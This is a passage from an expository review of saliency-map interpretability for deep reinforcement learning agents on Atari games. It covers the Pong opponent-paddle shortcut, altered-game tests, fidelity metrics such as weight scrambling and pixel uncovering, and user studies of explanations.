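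More variety was not enough by itself. When Weltevrede and colleagues kept a DQN exploring throughout training, it saw more of the grid but did worse on new layouts than a DQN trained with exploratory openings, and its value estimates were less accurate. They suggest that constant exploration fills the replay buffer with states whose training targets are wrong, because the agent has not learned what follows from them. After an exploratory opening, the agent plays on from the unusual state and learns its value. This may also be why random openings helped in Amidar, where the standard agent's value estimates were too high in every kind of unfamiliar state.

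## Does a map that highlights the right object show the right reason?

A saliency map can mark every object that matters in a game and still mislead a viewer about how the agent plays. The best-known example is from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps of PPO and DQN agents that had learned to beat the computer opponent. The maps marked the three moving objects, the ball and both paddles. A person would watch the same objects, so the agents seemed to be following the ball and trying to send it past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer return the ball.

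### How the shortcut came to light

A saliency map didn't reveal the problem. Delfosse and colleagues had built another kind of agent, called a SCoBot, so that people could read its decisions. A program gives the SCoBot a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and a second step computes relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, then picks the action.

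In Pong, the tree chose its action by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to examine the opponent, and they found that it follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, they recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, so the opponent's height accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's. The researchers suggest that the opponent may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers.

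They compare this to CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end of the level.

The tree describes only the SCoBot, so the researchers also tested whether agents that learn from pixels use the same shortcut. They made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The PPO agents fell from an average of 16.4 points on the normal game to about the level of random play (−20.7). The SCoBots also fell to about that level, and tests with different DQN agents gave similar drops.

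Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and trained it again. The new agent scored 17.5 on the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play with the opponent hidden, since its input never included the opponent's position. This shows that an agent can win without information about the opponent, but it isn't further evidence about what the pixel-based agents had learned.

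### Freezing the opponent

Hiding the opponent's paddle also changes how the screen looks. A network that has always seen two paddles might fail for that reason alone, even if it didn't use the opponent to find the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used a second version, the lazy enemy, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only after the agent has hit it back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes this version as having no visible changes. In it, the opponent's height doesn't follow the ball's while the agent is getting its paddle into position.

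*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) made the change by overwriting the console's memory during play. The opponent's height is stored in memory cells 21 and 50, but only writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game replaces the value in cell 50 at the next step. The program compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine its direction. While the ball is heading for the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent to the height at which it last hit the ball.

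PPO agents trained on the normal game averaged 16.0 points on it but −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent averaged 18.1 against it, so that version isn't harder to learn. The first group failed because of what they had learned from the normal game.

### Two functions with the same map

A simple example shows why the saliency maps gave no warning. Let *b* be the height of the ball and *e* the height of the opponent, and suppose that the two are equal throughout training. Two networks might compute these functions:

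$$f(b,e) = b\,e, \qquad g(b,e) = \frac{b^2+e^2}{2}$$

When *b* and *e* both equal *x*, each function outputs *x*², so no training example can distinguish them. Their gradients are:

$$\nabla f = (e,\,b), \qquad \nabla g = (b,\,e)$$

During training, *f* and *g* both have gradient (*x*, *x*), so their gradient maps are identical and mark the ball and the opponent equally. Hiding an input doesn't help much to tell the functions apart either. Setting either input to zero lowers *f* by *x*² and *g* by *x*²/2, so each map again marks the ball and the opponent equally, and the two maps look the same once each is scaled to its own maximum.

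Suppose the opponent freezes at 1 while the ball moves to 3. The first function outputs 3 and the second outputs 5. If the output should depend only on the ball, the correct answer is *b*², or 9, so both are wrong, by different amounts. Their maps on ordinary screens were the same, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the maps.

The maps do rule out some possibilities. A network that computed *e*², using only the opponent, would have the gradient (0, 2*x*), so its map would leave the ball dark. The Pong agents' maps marked the ball, which is some evidence that these agents used the ball as well as the opponent.

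The low scores against the lazy opponent are compatible with this. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at a weighted average of the two heights, 70% ball and 30% opponent:

$$p = 0.7\,b + 0.3\,e$$

In normal play the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height, so the agent's aim is good. If the opponent freezes 40 pixels away from the ball, the aim is off by 12 pixels. The agent then misses, because its paddle is 16 pixels high and the centre can be only about 8 pixels off. An agent that relies mostly on the ball could therefore still lose most of its points. *HackAtari* says that these agents follow the opponent instead of the ball, but the scores show only that the opponent's position matters to them.

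In the earlier paper, Delfosse and colleagues argue that the Pong results call the faithfulness of saliency maps into question. But a perfectly faithful map could have looked the same, because it would mark the opponent's paddle, which the agent does use. The mistake was to assume that the agent was looking at the opponent in order to beat it.

### Altering 17 games

The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games, most of them meant to make the game simpler or leave it equally hard. Blüml and colleagues used 32 of these, covering 17 games, to test agents trained only on the original games. The value-based agents were DQN, C51 and two newer DQN variants, i-DQN and MDQN. C51 models were available for only 12 of the games. The other agents were PPO, IMPALA (another actor-critic method) and several that receive objects instead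 of raw pixels. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames.

The researchers measured how much of its advantage over random play an agent gained or lost:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

*M* is the agent's score and *R* is a random player's score. In Pong, the DQN scored 19 in the original game and −15 against the lazy opponent, while a random player scores about −20.6 in both versions. The DQN's advantage over the random player fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, which gives a *PC* of −0.86.

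The other value-based agents also did badly against the lazy opponent. C51 fell from 5 to −13, i-DQN from 19 to −18 and MDQN from 20 to −16. PPO fell from 18 to −15, but IMPALA only fell from 9 to 6. IMPALA had trained on the same game, where the opponent was just as good a guide to the ball, so an agent can learn the game without depending on this cue.

The DQN did poorly on most of the other games, but not all. Its score in Ms. Pac-Man dropped from 4,232 to between 333 and 602 on three new mazes. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, its score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still. In Breakout it rose slightly, from 123 to 144, when all the bricks turned red, a colour change like the one in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

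### How people coped

A falling score is only surprising if the altered game is no harder than the original. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

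The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in the description of the experiment but 134 in the results. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so the published scores are probably based on 128 participants.

People did better in the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist with added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Their average score rose from 1,373 to 7,540 in Frostbite when the ice floes stopped moving, and from 2,626 to 12,192 in Seaquest without enemies.

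The comparison favours people. Everyone played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and no group kept playing the original to show how much practice alone would help. The participants may also have known what to expect, because the example instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped. The agents had no practice on the altered games and no instructions. Even so, practice alone probably can't explain a fivefold increase in Frostbite.

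Human players did poorly on both versions of Pong, averaging −15.2 on the original and −12.2 against the lazy opponent. The DQN scored −15 against the lazy opponent, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The DQN was therefore about as bad as a beginner on the altered game, but unlike the human players, it had been winning almost every point on the original.

### A shortcut or an unfamiliar picture?

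Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, because the agents fail on altered games that people find no harder than the originals. But the agents may have failed because the altered screens were unfamiliar to them, as Witty and colleagues' edited Amidar boards were to theirs.

Changes of colour are a useful comparison because they leave the rules and the movements alone. The table compares three of them with four changes to the gameplay. The last column is for PPO agents that receive binary masks, which are pictures that show where the objects are but not their colours:

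| Change | DQN, pixels | PPO, pixels | PPO, binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: player turned red in Boxing | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Colour: paddle and ball turned red in Breakout | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| Colour: new colours in River Raid | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Gameplay: lazy opponent in Pong | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Gameplay: fighters swap places in Boxing | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 |
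| Gameplay: ice floes stand still in Frostbite | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 |
| Gameplay: cars stand still in Freeway | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |

The colour changes hurt the pixel-based agents' scores as much as the gameplay changes did. In the altered River Raid, the DQN scored less than a random player, which gets about 1,476. In Boxing, the opponent fights as before when the player turns red, so the DQN may have collapsed because it failed to detect its own player. The collapse doesn't suggest that it had learned the wrong tactics. Identifying the player by its shade could also be called a shortcut, but it's a different fault from using the wrong object to locate the ball.

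An even smaller change affected the DQN in Space Invaders. Moving the shields one pixel to the right, which people would hardly notice, lowered its score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels lowered it to 475. This suggests that the DQN depends on exact positions, and the drop would be hard to explain as a mistaken strategy.

Unfamiliar colours don't fully explain the failures. Agents with binary masks kept their scores in all three colour tests, but they lost nearly all their points in Frostbite and Freeway and did worse than the pixel-based agents when the fighters swapped places. The objects' arrangement was still new to them, so these failures could come from unfamiliar positions as well as from shortcuts.

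Some variations also remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player's goal is to climb to the top and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more. The variation without danger has no monkeys, and the DQN's score there fell from 9,669 to 19. *HackAtari* (Delfosse et al.) reports that PPO agents scored zero on a similar version even when they trained on it. An agent that has never received a reward for reaching the top has no reason to go there, so its failure is little evidence of which pixels it was using before.

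The evidence of a shortcut is stronger in Pong than in the other games. The decision tree pointed to one cue, and the edit separated that cue from the ball without changing how anything looks. Agents trained on the edited game also did well. However, agents given binary masks saw the same three objects in the same new positions and lost only 7 points. They had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so either the simpler input or the shorter training may have made them less dependent on the opponent.

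Even in Pong, the scores can't completely rule out the possibility that unfamiliar positions confuse the agent, because separating the opponent from the ball means showing the network positions that hardly ever occur together in training. The direction of the agent's misses would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the agent uses the opponent to estimate the ball's height, its paddle should miss on the side where the opponent is standing, and by more when the opponent is farther from the ball. If the agent is merely confused, its misses should show no such pattern. An experimenter could record the direction and size of a DQN's misses without making a saliency map.

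### Objects, causes and relative positions

Giving an agent a list of objects removes the problem of colour but doesn't tell it which object to use. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes this point about Pong, where the opponent and the ball remain correlated even if the agent reasons about objects. The paper proposes extracting a causal model of the game that treats the ball's motion and the opponent's behaviour as separate mechanisms. An agent that plans with such a model should still be able to predict the ball's path when the opponent stops moving.

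Object-based agents coped better overall in the tests by Blüml and colleagues. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people had played. But most gameplay changes still caused large losses for the object-based agents as a group.

A follow-up from October 2026 suggests that part of the problem is how the agent receives the objects' positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents with the same network on 13 Atari games, using a method based on PPO. Both received the same objects. One got their positions measured from a fixed point on the screen, and the other got them measured from a chosen object, usually the player:

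$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}$$

If an enemy is at 70 and the player at 60, the agent with relative positions receives 10. It still receives 10 if both move 30 pixels to the right, so it doesn't have to relearn the same response for each part of the screen. On the HackAtari variations, it lost 4% of its score, while the agent with fixed positions lost 30%.

One agent performs much better than the other in altered games, and unfamiliar colours can't explain the difference because neither agent receives pixels as input. A map that marked the important objects might look the same for both. But relative positions don't remove the ambiguity in Pong, because if the ball and the opponent are always at the same height, they are also at the same height relative to the agent's paddle.

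In *JAXtari*, another follow-up from the same month, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules in the code. This allows more kinds of edits than overwriting memory, which can mostly just switch parts of a game off and can't change anything that isn't stored there, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games again performed worse on altered versions.

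These experiments used only PPO, so they don't add evidence about DQNs. But the rewritten games run much faster, and a PPO agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. This makes it practical to train a second agent on each altered game, as the 2024 experiments did for Pong, to check whether the game can be learned at all before attributing the original agent's low score to a shortcut.

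## Do saliency maps reflect the Q-network, and do they explain its values or its choices?

The saliency maps in Pong marked objects that the agents did use, but people misinterpreted them. A more basic failure is for a map not to reflect the network's computation. Researchers call how well a map reflects this computation its fidelity, and they commonly test it in two ways. In one test, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes. In the other, they gradually uncover a hidden screen, starting with the most salient pixels, and check how quickly the network's output recovers. Huber and colleagues applied both tests to DQNs in their benchmark of five saliency methods.

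### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the scrambling test for image classifiers. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original, using the rank correlation of the pixels' scores and two measures of visual similarity. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can't show what the network learned.

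Plain gradient maps passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which adds up the feature maps of a convolutional layer and gives more weight to those with a larger gradient. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was scrambled. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. On a Breakout screen, an edge detector would outline the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and a viewer could easily mistake these outlines for what the agent attends to.

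A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise do extremely well. One of the similarity measures includes this factor, for matching patches *A* and *B* of two maps:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero, and the test counts this as a strong reaction to scrambling. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

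Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its pattern when the upper layers' weights are scrambled. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, it can't affect the output whatever the upper weights are, so it should stay dark. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did worse than plain gradients in the scrambling test but better in a test that hid salient parts of the image. Binder has a stake in this because he helped to develop relevance propagation, but the argument about noise holds regardless. Scrambling can show that a method is useless but can't rank the methods that pass, and Huber and colleagues used it only to check for useless methods.

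### Five ways to score a pixel

The benchmark covers methods that hide parts of the screen and need only the network's outputs:

- Occlusion slides a small square of one colour across the screen. The score is the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action.
- The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues adds up the squared changes in all the outputs and halves the sum.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen hundreds or thousands of times. A pixel scores highly if the chosen action's Q-value tends to be high when the pixel is visible.
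- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and blacks out random combinations of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from which patches are visible, and uses the model's weights as scores.
- SARFA measures how much hiding something weakens the network's preference for the chosen action.

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed SARFA because the older formulas marked things unrelated to the agent's move. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount. The queen plays no part in the program's chosen tactic, but the occlusion and blurring formulas both give it a high score.

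SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares that sum to one. For the chosen action *â*, it computes how much this share falls when something in state *s* is hidden, which gives state *s′*:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

It then checks whether the change also rearranged the other actions. It computes the shares again without *â*, before and after the change, and measures the difference between them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*. The final score combines the two parts:

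$$K=\frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

An object's score is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, which is low if either is low. The score is therefore high only if hiding the object makes the chosen action less attractive without much changing how the other actions compare with one another.

### The same network, three different answers

Suppose a DQN has two actions, left and right, with Q-values of 50 and 51, so it moves right. Hiding the score display lowers both Q-values by 20, and the agent still moves right. Hiding the ball lowers only the Q-value for right, to 49, so the agent moves left.

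| What is hidden | Q-values (left, right) | Action | Occlusion | Blurring formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50, 51 | right | – | – | – |
| Score display | 30, 31 | right | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Ball | 50, 49 | left | 2 | 2 | about 0.63 |

The occlusion scores are 51 − 31 = 20 for the score display and 51 − 49 = 2 for the ball. The blurring formula gives ½(20² + 20²) = 400 for the display and ½(0² + 2²) = 2 for the ball. SARFA depends only on the gap between the Q-values. Moving right has a share of 0.731 with or without the display, so Δ*p* is zero. Removing the ball lowers that share to 0.269, so Δ*p* is 0.462. *K* is 1 because there is only one other action, which leaves no relative values among the other actions to change. The ball's SARFA score is therefore 2 × 0.462 / 1.462, or about 0.63.

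The score display would be ten times as bright as the ball on an occlusion map, 200 times as bright with the blurring formula, and dark on a SARFA map. All three maps are correct about the network. The display has a large effect on how much reward the network predicts but none on what the agent does, while the ball has a small effect on the prediction but determines the action. Methods can disagree about the same frame because some measure effects on predicted reward and others measure effects on the choice of action.

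The benchmark's appendix defines *K* as the divergence *D* instead of 1/(1 + *D*). That definition would give the ball a score of zero here, the opposite of what Puri and colleagues intended. It is probably a misprint, since SARFA did well in the benchmark at finding the pixels that affect the choice of action.

SARFA has its own weakness with DQNs, because the shares depend on the size of the Q-values. With Q-values of 15.00 and 15.04, about the average gap that Wang and colleagues measured in Seaquest, the better action has a share of 0.51. If hiding an object swaps the two values, the share falls to 0.49 and the object scores only about 0.04, even though the agent now chooses the other action. Puri and colleagues didn't face this problem directly, since they tested SARFA on chess and Go programs and on Greydanus and colleagues' Atari agents, which were not DQNs.

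### The blurring formula and the output layer

Huber and colleagues trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and ran both tests on 1,000 states from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly.

Scrambling the network's weights changed most of the maps about as much as it had changed maps from the best methods in earlier work on image classifiers. LIME did badly on one similarity measure that compares edges, probably because its patches have the same hard edges whatever the network does.

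A more serious problem with the blurring method was that its maps changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues scrambled the output layer. They tried to fix this in two ways. Replacing the blur with a black patch made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

Some algebra suggests why. A Q-value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so if hiding something changes these activations by Δ*h*, the blurring score is:

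$$S=\tfrac12\sum_{a}\big(w_a^{\top}\Delta h\big)^2$$

Now replace the weights *w*ₐ with independent random numbers that average zero and have variance σ². With *n* actions, the expected score is:

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\tfrac12\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

Even with random output weights, a pixel scores highly if it has a large effect on the hidden layer, which the researchers had not yet randomized. By contrast, the change in a single Q-value, *w*ₐᵀΔ*h*, can be positive or negative and averages zero across random weights, so the original pattern tends to disappear.

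This weakens the case for reading a blurring map as an explanation of why the agent chose its action. Much of the map may show what the hidden layers react to, including things the output layer hardly uses. Greydanus and colleagues' action maps used the same sum over all outputs, but the benchmark didn't test actor-critic agents like theirs.

### Uncovering the screen

For the second test, Huber and colleagues started with a completely hidden screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, in order of saliency. At each step they recorded the network's output for the action it had chosen on the full screen. If the map has found the right pixels, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. For the Q-value, the area is in effect an average over the *n* steps:

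$$\text{area}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_k,\hat a)}{Q(x,\hat a)}$$

Here *x* is the full screen and *x*ₖ is the screen after *k* steps. They also ran the test using the chosen action's advantage instead of its Q-value, without dividing by the advantage's original size. The Q-value version mostly measures whether a map finds the pixels that affect the state-value, while the advantage version measures whether it finds the pixels that affect the choice.

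They hid pixels by making them black or giving them random shades, and included maps of random numbers for comparison. The table gives the average areas for the two games that the agents played badly. The LIME column gives the results for SLIC, one of three ways of dividing the screen into patches.

| Game, measure and fill | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
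| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
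| Frostbite, Q-value, random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite, advantage, random | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

With black fill, the results fit the worked example. Occlusion was best at finding pixels that affect the Q-value, and SARFA was best at finding those that affect the advantage. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display, while maps from every other method regularly did. This supports the idea that the display mainly affects a DQN's predictions of reward and has little effect on its choice of action.

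With random fill, most of this success disappeared. The random map got the highest area for the advantage in Frostbite and also in Space Invaders, where it got 0.89 and the best real methods got 0.87. These margins are too small to show that random maps are better, since the areas in Space Invaders had a standard deviation of about 4 across states. But these results also give no evidence that the real methods found anything. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, with versions of LIME doing best on three of the four measures.

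The collapse came mainly from testing maps with a different fill from the one used to make them. In these tests, the occlusion and SARFA maps had been made by painting areas black. When Huber and colleagues made the occlusion maps with grey instead, the Q-value area for Ms. Pac-Man with random fill rose from 0.54 to 2.98, the highest of any method. With black fill it fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below the random map. SARFA changed in the same way when they replaced black with blurring. Grey maps may do better with random fill because random shades average out to grey. A map seems to show how sensitive the network is to one way of hiding parts of the image, and may reveal little about its sensitivity to others.

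Maps made by blurring also did best with random fill and poorly with black, although blurring was meant to avoid this dependence. RISE came closest to working with both fills, but it did considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA did with a matching fill.

The areas above 1 also cast doubt on the test. An area of 3.08 means that partly hidden screens had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the full screen, but hiding most of the maze does not triple the player's prospects. The network's outputs are unreliable for screens unlike those in its training, and the test gives higher scores to maps that happen to uncover pixels in an order that produces high Q-values. Huber and colleagues also chose each method's settings by their results on this same test, after trying 4,918 combinations on a small set of states, so the published areas somewhat overstate how well the methods perform.

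### Gradient maps

The benchmark leaves out gradient methods, which Rosynski and colleagues compared on dueling double DQNs and A3C agents. They preferred guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had rejected. Plain gradient maps were noisy, while guided backpropagation marked most of the important objects consistently from frame to frame. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the comparison with edge detectors does not seem to apply to deep reinforcement learning.

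Their evidence doesn't settle whether the maps reflect what the network has learned, because they judged the maps by eye and don't list scrambling the layers among their experiments. An edge detector would also mark objects steadily. The programming errors they found with guided backpropagation are better evidence, since an edge detector would have produced the same picture whether or not the network was faulty. But these errors were wrongly connected layers, and a method could react to those without reflecting what a working network has learned.

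They also expected Grad-CAM to highlight a particular fish in Seaquest when the submarine was about to attack or avoid it, but found no visible relationship between the highlighted objects and the agent's actions. Grad-CAM had passed the scrambling test on image classifiers, so passing that test doesn't show that a map explains the agent's choices.

One of their dueling double DQNs shows the difference between values and choices. This agent played Seaquest but had never learned to surface. When its oxygen ran out, the map of the value stream marked the oxygen bar. The map of the advantage stream marked a fish at the height where the submarine stayed and shot, and hardly marked two fish at other heights. The agent had apparently learned that an empty oxygen bar means little further reward, but not what to do about it.

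### Predictions, behaviour and outcomes

Research on Shapley values makes the distinction between explaining values and explaining choices more precise. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all combinations of other features that might be known. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), applying Shapley values to a value function explains its predictions but not the agent's performance, because the calculation assumes that the agent will still see every feature when it acts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) likewise argues that explaining predictions can show which features are informative, but not how they shape behaviour.

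*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between an agent's predictions, its behaviour and the outcome of that behaviour. It explains the outcome through the return the agent would actually get if it had to act in a given state without knowing a given feature, but followed its usual policy in every other state.

In the worked example, hiding the score display changes the prediction by 20 but not the action, so the agent's return would stay the same. Hiding the ball changes the prediction by only 2 but sends the paddle the wrong way, which could lose a life. An outcome explanation would therefore rank the ball far above the display. Occlusion and SARFA maps don't measure this effect on the return, because neither method involves continuing the game to see what happens. SARFA would give the ball the same saliency even if moving left were harmless.

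### Can the fidelity scores be trusted?

Fills also cause problems outside Atari. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that the existing scores for image classifiers were unreliable measures of fidelity and advised researchers to use several. The benchmark therefore has four versions of the uncovering test, and their results conflicted.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 saliency methods on an image classifier using deletion, a test that hides the most salient pixels first and measures how fast the output falls. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill. They proved that this happens even in a linear model. For example, let the output be 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with pixel values *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 0.9:

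| Way of altering a pixel | Change from *x*₁ | Change from *x*₂ | More important pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 0.3 | 0.9 | *x*₂ |
| Add noise that averages 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | *x*₁ |

Both answers are correct, each for a different way of altering the pixels. In the linear case, occlusion and RISE do better when pixels are set to zero, while plain gradients do better when noise is added.

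Rankings under the uncovering test were more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. The test starts from an image that is all fill, and 80% of the score comes from images unlike anything in the training data. It favours methods that quickly uncover enough for the image to look familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill that produces no activity in the network's last hidden layer. For a DQN, the Q-values on such an image would equal the output layer's constants *b*ₐ, so the starting point would at least be well defined.

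Black fill causes another problem in Atari games, where much of the screen is already black. Painting a black square over an open tunnel in Breakout changes nothing, so the tunnel gets an occlusion score of zero however much the network relies on it. Editing the game to put the bricks back would test whether the network relies on the tunnel, and would produce a screen that the network might have seen.

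Recent studies in other fields have found the same dependence. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used deletion to test saliency maps of a breast-scan classifier, where lower scores are better. With black fill, the best method scored 0.346 and random maps scored 0.355. When they removed patches inside the network, so that no artificial colour appeared, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The same maps looked barely better than random in the first test and clearly better in the second. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, therefore treats such scores as complementary evidence, not as definitive measures.

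In Poolpol and colleagues' study, the equivalent of explaining all actions instead of one was averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all the possible diagnoses. This worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The researchers recommend comparing single-output maps only with each other. Combining outputs may also partly explain why the blurring method did poorly on the advantage in the DQN benchmark. It was the only one of the five methods to combine all the outputs without singling out the chosen action.

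An uninformative map can also score well. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two maps of the same image, one focused and one that highlights much more than the network needs. Their scores were nearly the same, at 0.981 and 0.986 when the image was uncovered and 0.118 each under deletion. Similarly, an Atari map that marked the ball and half the wall could score as well as one that marked only the ball.

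Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a separate network to produce maps optimized for the uncovering test. Their maps beat those of other methods on average and also passed the scrambling test. Training on the uncovering test is the obvious way to make good maps if the test measures fidelity. But if it also gives high scores for strange outputs on strange screens, as the areas above 1 suggest for DQNs, training on it could make the maps worse.

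The scores would still disagree even with a perfect fill. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the marked pixels alone preserve the output. Comprehensiveness measures whether the output falls when only the marked pixels are missing. Suppose a Pong network can infer the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and needs only one of them. A map that marks just the ball is sufficient. But hiding the ball does nothing while the paddle is visible, so the map fails on comprehensiveness because it omits the paddle, which the network can use as a shortcut. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a criterion according to what they take the explanation to mean.

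Researchers who present a saliency map of a DQN should state which output it describes, how the method hid the pixels, and whether their claim is about the network's values or its choices.

A firmer check needs a network for which the right answer is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tests the fidelity scores themselves this way. For Atari agents, Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they had added the relevant feature to the screen themselves. Researchers could do the same with a DQN, using two coloured patches. One would signal a bonus that arrives whatever the agent does, and the other would show which direction earns a point. If the Q-values confirmed that the network had learned both, the first patch would matter for value and the second for choice. Researchers could then see which saliency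 methods distinguish the two roles.

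## Do people judge agents better with these explanations?

Atrey and colleagues found that researchers rarely test the claims they base on saliency maps. Several groups have shown explanations to volunteers and measured whether the volunteers then judged an agent more accurately. In some studies, volunteers had to predict the agent's next move or find a fault in the agent, so their answers could be marked right or wrong. Satisfaction and trust are weaker measures, because a misleading explanation can also satisfy people.

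### A hint hidden in the picture

Greydanus and colleagues asked volunteers to find a fault in some agents. They trained networks to copy the moves of a strong "expert" agent, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. For some networks, a few extra pixels at the top of each frame revealed the expert's most likely move. For the control networks, the same pixels had random values. After three million frames, all the networks scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

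They then showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which had the more robust strategy:

| | Control network (correct) | Network with hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Video with saliency | 18 | 8 | 5 |

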